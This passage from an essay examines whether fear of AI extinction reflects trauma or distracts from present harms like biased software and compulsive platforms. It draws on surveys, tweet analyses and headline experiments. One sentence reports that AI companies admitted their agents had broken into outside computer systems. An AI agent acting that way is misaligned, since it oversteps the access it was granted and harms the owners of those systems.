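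He gave no evidence about anyone's infancy. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* reports the closest data on the people he had in mind, a survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 54% reported anxiety or worry, though few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Only 22% reported fear of death, which gives little support to his father's theory unless the fear is unconscious. The survey measured distress, not its source, so someone who was anxious because the danger is real would have given the same answers.

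Some readers lost patience with the claim that fear of AI is displaced. One wrote that building a superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behaviour is dangerous whether or not Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were held as babies. This reader also found it implausible that childhood trauma had distorted so many accomplished researchers' judgement on this subject without affecting the rest of their work.

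Others proposed simpler causes. Believing in doom can be a relief, because everyday duties such as paying bills no longer matter if the world is about to end. Forecasts that catastrophe is near may also give people company, because those who share them feel they are facing something together. Either cause could lead a community to overestimate a danger without any trauma, and both would be easier to investigate than experiences in infancy.

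One reader suggested judging what drives people's concern about AI by what they talk about. The date of the catastrophe is gripping, but it matters less for deciding what to do than its popularity would suggest. Research into the internal workings of AI models is much less exciting but more useful for planning. People driven by emotion would therefore talk too much about dates, while people trying to solve the problem would talk more about the research. The reader's impression was that the community contains both kinds and that the emotional kind is probably the majority. Someone could check this by counting posts.

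### When a belief's cause matters

Another reader accused Valentine of Bulverism, which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. Bulverism is a variety of the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as arguing for a conclusion solely from the origin of a claim.

How a belief originated can bear on whether it's true, though. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, works through different cases of someone believing that the cat is on the mat. If a woman with good eyesight formed this belief by looking at the mat in daylight from a few feet away, the cause of her belief is a good reason to think it's true, because beliefs formed that way almost always are.

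It is much harder to argue that a belief is false because of how it was formed. Suppose a man believes the cat is on the mat because a Magic 8 Ball told him so. The ball is unreliable, but it is still right about half the time. Discrediting it takes away his reason for the belief but doesn't give anyone a reason to think the cat is somewhere else. The method would count as evidence against the belief only if it were what Klement calls anti-reliable, producing false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such methods are rare and suggests teenagers who are determined to disagree with their parents about everything as an example.

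The same reasoning applies to fear of AI, and some invented numbers make it clearer. A man who knows nothing about the subject thinks there's a 10% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous. Then he learns that his sister, who works in the field, is terrified of it. If people like her are terrified 60% of the time when there is a danger and 20% of the time when there isn't, her fear should raise his estimate to 25%:

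(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

Now he learns that half the people in her field have an old trauma that would make them terrified either way. The 60% becomes 80% and the 20% becomes 60%, so her fear should raise his estimate only to about 13%. If everyone in the field had the trauma, her fear would give him no information, and his estimate would return to 10%. He would have no reason to go lower, because fear she would have felt anyway isn't evidence of safety.

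He should judge his sister's reasons if he can follow them, and treat her fear as evidence only if he can't. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, uses the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since established the structure so firmly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky thinks the source should count when the evidence is less clear, and that people who lose faith in a source should reconsider everything they learned from it. But he warns against trying to settle a technical question by psychoanalysing people: "If technical arguments exist, they get priority." This is a good rule, though it also helps Yudkowsky, whom critics often psychoanalyse.

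The case for AI risk is not settled. Researchers have arguments and a growing number of experiments, but nobody has observed a superintelligence, so it still matters somewhat how people arrived at their estimates. Valentine replied to those who cited the arguments that distress could affect how convincing an argument seems. The case for doom would seem compelling to people who were projecting a danger as well as to people who were seeing one.

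One reader replied that the important question is whether there is a danger. People might be terrified or calm whether or not there is one, so the reader thought terror should be corrected for, as a statistician would correct for age. Many people in the community put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 5% to 20%. The reader argued that if they lowered these figures somewhat to allow for their own fear, they would still have good reason to do much the same work.

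The usual way to correct for a person's state of mind is to have someone else check their claim. If a nervous engineer says a bridge is about to fall, a calm one can redo the calculations. Another reader pointed out that many leading researchers signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss the worry as coming from cranks. An emotional habit picked up on a web forum can hardly explain why scientists who had their own careers and took no part in the forum signed it, though their signatures don't prove that the worry is correct.

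### The same test for people who aren't afraid

People who dismiss AI risk also have motives and personal histories that could shape their views. An investor with most of her savings in AI companies, a programmer who enjoys his job at one of them, and anyone who wants to avoid worrying would all like to believe that the technology is safe. The executives who called talk of extinction a distraction in 2023 had commercial interests. Alexander joked that Chiang, who writes science fiction, was bound to think that other people's fears were science fiction.

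Dismissing a fear can be comfortable, as one of Valentine's readers recalled from the covid pandemic. The reader told a woman when they had last taken a covid test and what they had done since. She answered that they looked well and would be healthier if they didn't think about covid too much. Her advice probably made both of them feel better, but it didn't help establish whether either of them had the virus. Valentine's parents had a better reason for their calm, since they had seen several prophecies fail, but they would have been just as calm about a true one.

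Valentine recovered from something terrible by treating his fear as an illusion, so he might naturally see the same illness in others. Several readers accused him of the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own. But his experience may equally have taught him to notice something they couldn't. People who work on AI safety, for their part, have a motive to exaggerate the danger, because their careers depend on there being one.

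Explanations like these are easy to invent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested heavily discounting arguments from any group that will make money if it persuades people, but an AI company might profit both from seeming powerful and from seeming safe. The motives on the two sides would cancel out only if they were equally strong, and nobody has measured either.

### Checking in 2028

Valentine thought that if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", meaning June 2025, the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a certain level. He chose the date largely because by then people would know how much of *AI 2027* had come true. That widely read scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI progress becoming extremely fast within about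 two years.

He admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today". Readers also told him that he had the wrong date. One said that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts expected the crucial developments between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be no surprise under about 80% of the recorded predictions. An *AI 2027* author wrote that his forecast had moved about a year later and now gave even odds by the end of 2028. Another reader pointed out that a delay would show that superintelligence was further away, but would be very little evidence of how dangerous it would be when it came.

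Valentine conceded that he had misunderstood the forecasts and that it was much harder than he had thought to find a date the whole community would accept. He complained that if people had to wait until 2036 to learn they had been frightening themselves for no good reason, they would have lost ten years. Predictions nobody could check for a decade, he said, were starting to sound like astrology. His complaint is reasonable, though the problem lies partly in the subject itself.

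By December 2026 the appointment was still 13 months away, but his condition already looked hard to meet. One reader had said in 2025 that they would become somewhat less confident that existing methods could lead to superintelligence if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. AI companies had also admitted that their agents had broken into outside computer systems. Unlike a Shepard tone, which never gets any higher, AI had clearly become more capable since the middle of 2025.

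Some of Valentine's other predictions had also come true. People kept saying, as he had expected, that the decisive moment was just around the corner. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year he had expected a longer wait, though, and he gave the progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in a debate that Patel hosted the same month, giving 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. The research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task from its own work. So someone whose job hadn't changed much could still truthfully say that life felt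 about the same as in 2025.

None of this tests the theory about trauma. The progress in mathematics shows that people who expected rapid advances were right about that, but they could still have been affected by past trauma. It also doesn't settle whether a machine that proves theorems will be dangerous. If progress had stalled, the forecasters might simply have misjudged a difficult technology.

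A reader proposed checking this more directly by measuring how people feel, using PANAS (a standard mood questionnaire) or heart rates from smartwatches. Researchers could then test whether people feel worse after they become convinced of AI risk, and whether people who take up exercise or meditation become less convinced. Valentine loved the idea and offered to help design the study.

The order of events would matter most. Valentine's account would gain support if people who came to fear AI had been unusually distressed for years beforehand, and if those who recovered then lowered their estimates of the danger. It would lose support if their distress usually began after they encountered the arguments for AI risk, and their estimates stayed the same after they recovered. The researchers should also follow people who dismiss the risk, and check whether employees of AI companies become more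 worried after they leave and sell their shares.

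## Whether worry about future AI reduces a person's worry about present harms

Fear of future AI, whatever its cause, could reduce a person's concern about everything else. This is the argument's fourth premise applied to one person. The woman with the phone would worry so much about superintelligence that she stopped minding how her video app affects her evenings. Critics usually treat this effect as obvious, but psychologists have tested it, mostly with dangers unrelated to AI.

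### A limited capacity for worry

In 1991 Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a limited supply of emotional resources for coping with events, which runs down with use and then recovers. This would explain why people often prefer to get bad news over several days rather than all at once. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, applied the idea to danger and called it the finite pool of worry. On this hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

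Weber's main evidence came from an experiment with Argentine farmers. The farmers planned their crops for a season and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. Then they planned the same season again, this time with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the climate rose, and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. In both rounds, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

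The hypothesis predicts this result, but there is another possible explanation. A farmer who has just seen a forecast of drought may lower his worry rating for politics from 8 to 6 because politics now seems a smaller problem than drought. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this rational prioritisation, in which people facing several threats deliberately decide which can wait. It would produce the same ratings even if there were no limit on how much people could worry.

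Worry is different from attention. A man who has found a lump can forget it during a football match and be just as afraid afterwards. A companion hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, is only that thinking more about one threat means thinking less about others. This is closer to what critics of AI safety claim, and it's easier to believe, since time spent reading about one threat can't be spent reading about another.

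Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people who do one thing about a danger feel less worried and don't take other steps that would also help. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking and miss a second. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47), though storage may have reduced some farmers' need for insurance.

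If the bias is real, it could distract even someone who is still able to worry about present harms. Suppose the woman with the phone donates to a charity that works on extinction risk. She may feel that she has done her part about AI and never set a time limit on the app. No one seems to have tested this for AI.

### Climate change during the pandemic

COVID-19 was an unusually good chance to test both hypotheses, because almost everyone developed a major new worry within a few weeks and researchers already had data on how people felt about climate change.

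*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change is didn't detectably change. On the fourth, ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When they had to pick the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

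Lorraine Whitmarsh, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier reported that the 2008 recession did reduce concern about climate change. The paper suggests that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Worries about deepfakes or biased software are much newer than worries about the climate, so they may be easier to dislodge, as concern about the climate apparently was in 2008.

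The survey has a weakness as a test of worry, since it measured whether people thought climate change was real and serious, and a person can still think so while worrying less. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry itself in the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change fell as worry about COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change didn't fall. This is some of the best evidence against the hypothesis, and Weber, who did the most to spread it, co-wrote the paper.

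An earlier version of that work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), draws on 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. About 15,000 of the responses came from surveys that followed people over time. When someone's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Psychologists call this affect generalisation, and it is the opposite of what a finite pool of worry would produce. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) also finds that concern about the climate and the environment intensified in Germany, at least for a time.

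Attention to climate change on social media did fall sharply early in the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share mentioning "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined all the links that people in the United States shared on Facebook. On a typical day before late March 2020, 0.25% of the links were about climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months, the figure was 0.05%.

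The number of climate links fell along with their share, so the falling share was not only the result of more posts about the virus. The number recovered briefly that autumn, when wildfires were burning across the western states. *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (Marshall, 2020) reports a similar pattern in Google searches, which soared after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019. By the following summer, searches on environmental issues had dropped to new lows.

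In their poster, Sisco and colleagues reported that as COVID-19 took up more of the news and of Twitter, climate change and terrorism got less attention, but unemployment and the economy got more. This is likely because people were losing their jobs to the pandemic, so stories about it often covered the economy too. Coverage of extinction and deepfakes may overlap in the same way, because both are AI topics. An article about superintelligence may well also discuss biased hiring software.

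### Whether people felt less afraid

Some researchers think the surveys missed a real fall in worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh looked for it in the wording of nearly 19 million climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 (Stony Brook Medicine, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, 2022). In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), they report that as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, climate tweets became less negative and expressed less fear and anger.

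*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeats the analysis with nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It uses three standard methods of scoring emotional language and controls for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the presidential election. Fear and anxiety about the climate again fell during surges of the virus. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, roughly as one would expect if people's capacity for worry recovers or they get used to a threat.

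The Twitter data are the best recent evidence for the finite pool of worry, and they deserve some weight because the users weren't answering a researcher's questions. Spisak and colleagues point out that survey respondents may claim to be concerned because it sounds respectable.

The words in a day's tweets also depend on who is tweeting. Suppose that 1,000 people each post once about the climate on a normal day. Of these, 400 are frightened members of the public, half of whom use fearful words, and 600 are journalists and campaign staff who never do. That makes 200 fearful posts, or 20%. When the virus surges, half of the frightened people post about that instead. The share of fearful posts falls to 100 out of 800, or 12.5%, although nobody has become less frightened of climate change. Counting words can't distinguish this from a real fall in worry, but a survey that follows the same people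 can.

A more extreme threat might reduce other worries more. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts. The review says the evidence that one worry reduces another is mixed overall, and it warns that worry isn't the same as anxiety.

In all these studies, a close and obvious danger competes with a more distant one. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) explains that war and climate change differ in how immediate, tangible and personal they are. Critics of AI safety claim the reverse effect, that worry about a speculative danger crowds out worry about harms people can already see. If a pandemic barely reduced most people's worry about the climate, it would be surprising if fear of future AI did much to reduce their worry about deepfakes.

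That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who expects superintelligence in two years. To her, extinction may feel like the immediate threat and biased loan software like the distant one. She might still agree that the software is a serious problem but go months without reading about it.

### Experiments with headlines about AI

The most direct test of the distraction hypothesis so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The researchers preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

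Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

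Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question combined two separate judgments, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing. Under the distraction hypothesis, the rows on immediate harms should have minus signs. The figures in brackets are P values, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the P values are adjusted upwards.

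| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

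The headlines raised how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In February they also raised how capable people thought it was of causing immediate harm, which looks more like worry about future harm increasing worry about present harm than reducing it. The June result was in the same direction but too weak to rely on.

People were also more concerned about immediate harms from the start. In the June experiment, they rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms could end humanity. This pattern held in every group, including people who had just read five headlines about catastrophe.

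### The result that points the other way

One result in the table supports the critics. In May, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 threshold, but it is nearly as strong evidence as a value of 0.049 would be.

The lower impact rating may be a contrast effect. Someone who has just read about human extinction may rate the impact of a biased hiring program 6 instead of 7 because she now has something worse in mind for the top of the scale. She may still care just as much about the people who don't get the job. The same headlines also seemed to raise the perceived likelihood of immediate harms by 0.36 points, although that could easily be chance. If she had started at 7 for both likelihood and impact, multiplying the two would give 49 without the headlines and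 7.36 × 6.58, or 48.4, with them, so by that measure her concern would hardly change.

The June experiment's estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, so it didn't reproduce the fall. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so the true effect on those participants could be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. This rules out a fall as large as the one in May, but not a small one. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

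In the May experiment, half of the participants were British and each person rated one statement of each type, whereas in the June experiment the participants were all American and rated every statement. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but the title of their paper is more definite. They have shown that any effect of a few headlines on ordinary people's concern is probably small and might be in either direction.

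### What the experiments leave open

An experiment with one short exposure can't show what a year of repeated exposure does to a person. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, while the woman with the phone watched forty videos in an evening, and her app will offer her more tomorrow.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the sample wasn't chosen to include people who were already deeply worried about AI. Critics often have such people in mind, like the programmer who reads about extinction every night or the student who changes careers because of it. An average across several thousand participants doesn't show whether these people have stopped caring about biased software or care about it more than other people do.

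The experiments also measured people's stated opinions, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about attention. The two can diverge, as in the pandemic studies, where people's stated concern about the climate persisted while their posts about it fell sharply. Similarly, someone could read headlines about existential risk, rate the threat of deepfakes as highly as before, and then spend their time reading about superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition for responsible AI development, but a person might sign it out of concern about extinction, deepfakes or both.

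The immediate harms included biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, which are mostly complaints about AI as a tool rather than about digital platforms. Misinformation is also a problem on platforms, but compulsive scrolling and feeds that reward anger are separate concerns. Reading about extinction could leave people just as worried about biased software while making the harms of their video app seem trivial.

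A better experiment would last for months. Researchers could pay people to read a weekly newsletter about existential risk from AI, pay a control group to read one about gardening, and log what both groups read, shared and gave money to. They could also ask about compulsive use of platforms, and recruit some people who were already frightened of future AI. If the AI newsletter's readers spent less time on news about platforms than the control group did, that would be good evidence of distraction, even if they still said they were worried about the platforms' harms.

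### People who worry about several AI risks

Many people who worry about one danger from AI also worry about others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. At least 17% must have had both worries, because the two figures add up to 117%. Various polls also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%, which suggests a similar minimum for people who worry about both jobs and loss of control.

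Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis to find which of their participants' answers tended to go together. Existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, so a person's view of one extinction scenario predicts their view of other extinction scenarios better than it predicts their view of deepfakes. People evidently don't have a single level of fear about AI that determines all their answers. But separate factors can still be correlated, positively or negatively, so this doesn't settle whether one worry reduces the other.

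Defenders of AI safety might be tempted to use a positive correlation as proof that nothing is being crowded out. It wouldn't prove that. Let *T* be the hours a person spends on AI in a week, *E* the hours on extinction and *P* the hours on present harms, so that

*E* + *P* = *T*

If a policy analyst spends ten hours a week on AI and her neighbour spends one, and each splits that time evenly between extinction and present harms, the analyst spends more time on both topics than her neighbour does. In a population of people who all split their time this way, the correlation between *E* and *P* would be 1. But if the analyst has only ten hours, each extra hour she spends on extinction still leaves one hour less for present harms.

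General anxiety could make people with one worry more likely to have another, even if each worry slightly reduced the other, just as it could link platform use and fear of AI. Worries can also seem to reduce each other when they don't. The Argentine farmers who worried most about politics worried least about the climate, but some of them may have had a large tax bill, which gave them more reason to worry about politics, and good irrigation, which gave them less reason to worry about the climate.

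Only an experiment or a study that follows the same people over time can separate these possibilities. Surveys by Sisco and colleagues followed the same people and found that a person's worries about COVID-19 and climate change rose together. No published study seems to have done this for worries about extinction from AI and the harms of platforms.

### Which warnings about AI move people

Existential risk can displace the public's worry about present harms only if it worries people in the first place, and it appears not to worry them much. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

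The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times, so a typical message came up three or four times per person. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method prevents people from calling everything very important.

Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive and ranked it fourth of six. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the theme seems to matter more there than the wording. Scores for the mental health messages were much less consistent. A single message about an AI therapist lowered that theme's average, which would otherwise have been neutral.

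The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand tighter control of AI. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience. The claim about death relies on terror management theory, whose claims about attitudes have held up poorly. The claim about experience fits better with Weber's argument that people respond much more strongly to dangers they have lived through than to ones they know from descriptions.

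Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case for their view, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion and policy. They reply that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That may be right, but it means the weakness of extinction messages depends on what people have seen so far, and a serious accident with AI could change the ranking quickly.

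The method also ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. The ranking doesn't show that a person who responds to a warning about jobs becomes less open to one about extinction. It also relies on people predicting what would make them act, which they may not do well. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

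Search data agree with the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even when the open letter and the statement on extinction came out in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm apparently did more to interest the public in regulation than two years of warnings about extinction. All of this evidence predates the September 2026 warnings by Anthropic employees, which may have reached people whom the earlier warnings didn't.

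Many people in Seismic's research also brought up social media companies and their leaders as a problem when they talked about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think that years of coverage of what social media does to children have prepared people to worry about chatbots. If they're right, concern about platforms and concern about AI have been reinforcing each other, at least where children are involved. Legislators, editors and foundations could still neglect platforms even if the public worries about them, because their money and time are limited.

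## Whether future AI crowds out present harms in news, law and funding

Even if people can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation has a fixed annual budget. So the distraction hypothesis could be true of institutions even though Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of it in individuals.

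An essay in the science magazine Undark grants that society can deal with both kinds of harm in theory, but argues that money and attention run short in practice. It adds that the 2023 statement on extinction risk used the word "priority", which implies that something else must rank lower.

Even when attention and money are limited, more for future AI may not mean less for the harms of existing platforms. The US Senate committee that handles technology also handles fisheries, so a hearing on superintelligence could replace one on either recommender systems or fisheries. Many newspapers assign each reporter to a subject, and a technology reporter who spends the week on extinction risk has less time to cover video feeds. But editors can also move reporters from other subjects, as many did when Russia invaded Ukraine. The trade-off is most direct for a foundation officer who has only one AI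 grant to award.

### The argument in formal terms

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' case as an argument with two premises. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
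4. Political leaders concentrate on laws about possible future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. It follows that such talk is a distraction.

Written this way, the argument needs all four effects, so disproving one would defeat it. But critics could make their case without all four. If legislators ignored present harms, that would be a distraction whatever happened to investment. Each effect therefore needs its own test, and Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each one happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

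Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of future AI caused the increase. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and alarmed other people at the same time.

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about where AI was heading, and former OpenAI executives later founded Anthropic as a more cautious rival. Worry about existential risk therefore helped to create two of the companies at the centre of the AI boom. That worry may have made some present harms worse by speeding up the technology, but this is different from drawing attention away from them. As the industry grows, regulators have more reason to examine it.

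Executives have a prominent voice in AI policy. But academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement alongside them, and Swoboda and colleagues think that executives owe their influence to money and power they already had. The tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products without any talk of extinction, usually by playing down the dangers. Such talk might still give AI executives extra influence, because a senator who believes that AI could kill everyone has a reason to consult the people building it.

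There is little evidence either way on whether companies steer the public towards future risks. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from warning regulators about risks from its technology. Swoboda and colleagues cite both cases, but two cases are too few to show how companies across the industry talk. Their stronger argument is that telling people AI might end the world is a risky way to avoid regulation, because it's likely to make them want more of it.

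The evidence from lawmaking goes against the critics' claim that future AI crowds out present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that there could be some distraction. For example, a team worried about bias might spend its time cleaning training data, which a team worried about extinction might consider useless. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their version of the argument also leaves out the simplest form of the complaint,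 made in Undark, that a budget can run out even if everyone involved is sincere and there is no hype or lobbying.

### Who gains from distant dangers

The strongest recent versions of the argument are about who benefits. O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about warehouse workers, surveillance and biased software into puzzles about controlling a machine that doesn't exist. In his view, the executives who warn about the machine then become indispensable. He counts feeds that promote anxiety, depression and eating disorders among the neglected harms. He says these harms get a fraction of the attention and money that go to imagined catastrophes, but he gives no figures.

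His evidence about governments is more specific. Biden's order mentioned civil rights and labour, but its firmest requirements made companies training very large models share safety information with the government. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act regulates present harms but also has a section on systemic risks from the most general models.

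This is a fair reply to anyone who counts topics, since a government can mention ten harms in an order and impose duties about only one. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared, so the order is poor evidence of where American policy was heading.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, argue that if AI stays under control, companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Existential risk therefore costs investors nothing in the near term. A company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid answering for harms that have already happened.

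AI companies have an incentive to shift attention from present harms to future ones, but only while nobody regulates the future ones. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let California sue developers of the largest models over catastrophes, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. A pause in training would also have cost them money immediately.

Meta fits the theory poorly. It has more to lose from scrutiny of social media feeds than almost any other company, so under the theory it should have welcomed a debate about extinction, but its president of global affairs complained about one. OpenAI fits better, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement and also, as Undark points out, warned that the company would leave Europe if the rules became too burdensome.

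Fear of future AI could also unintentionally weaken regulation. If American policymakers believe that AI will decide humanity's fate, they may conclude that China must not develop it first and that strict rules would slow America down. This reasoning, which Undark describes, would weaken rules on hiring software as much as rules on superintelligence. But a politician can fear losing to China without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

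Foundations may face a more lopsided choice between present and future harms than legislatures do. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory help each other, but they think this no longer holds when people multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives.

In a hypothetical case, a foundation officer can pay for a project that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or for a project on platforms that saves 100 lives. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction project saves 8 lives on average, so she should choose the platform project. If she also counts 10 trillion people who might live in the future, the extinction project saves about 10,000, and she should choose that instead. The platform project would then have to save more than 10,000 lives to be the better choice. But this method affects only the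 donors who use it, and it reduces funding for work on platforms only if those donors would otherwise have paid for that work.

Müller and Spielkamp also describe a link between foundations and the Senate. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich then led a series of forums on AI policy with three other senators. The placement shows that the funder had access, but the forums' agenda is a better test of its influence. Of the nine forums, held in late 2023, one was about doomsday scenarios, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

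### The first attempt to measure it

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, noticed that people on both sides were making confident claims about whether fear of future AI distracts from present harms, but almost nobody had looked for data. He collected five kinds of evidence, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on his results. He says he is closer to the AI safety community than to the AI ethics community.

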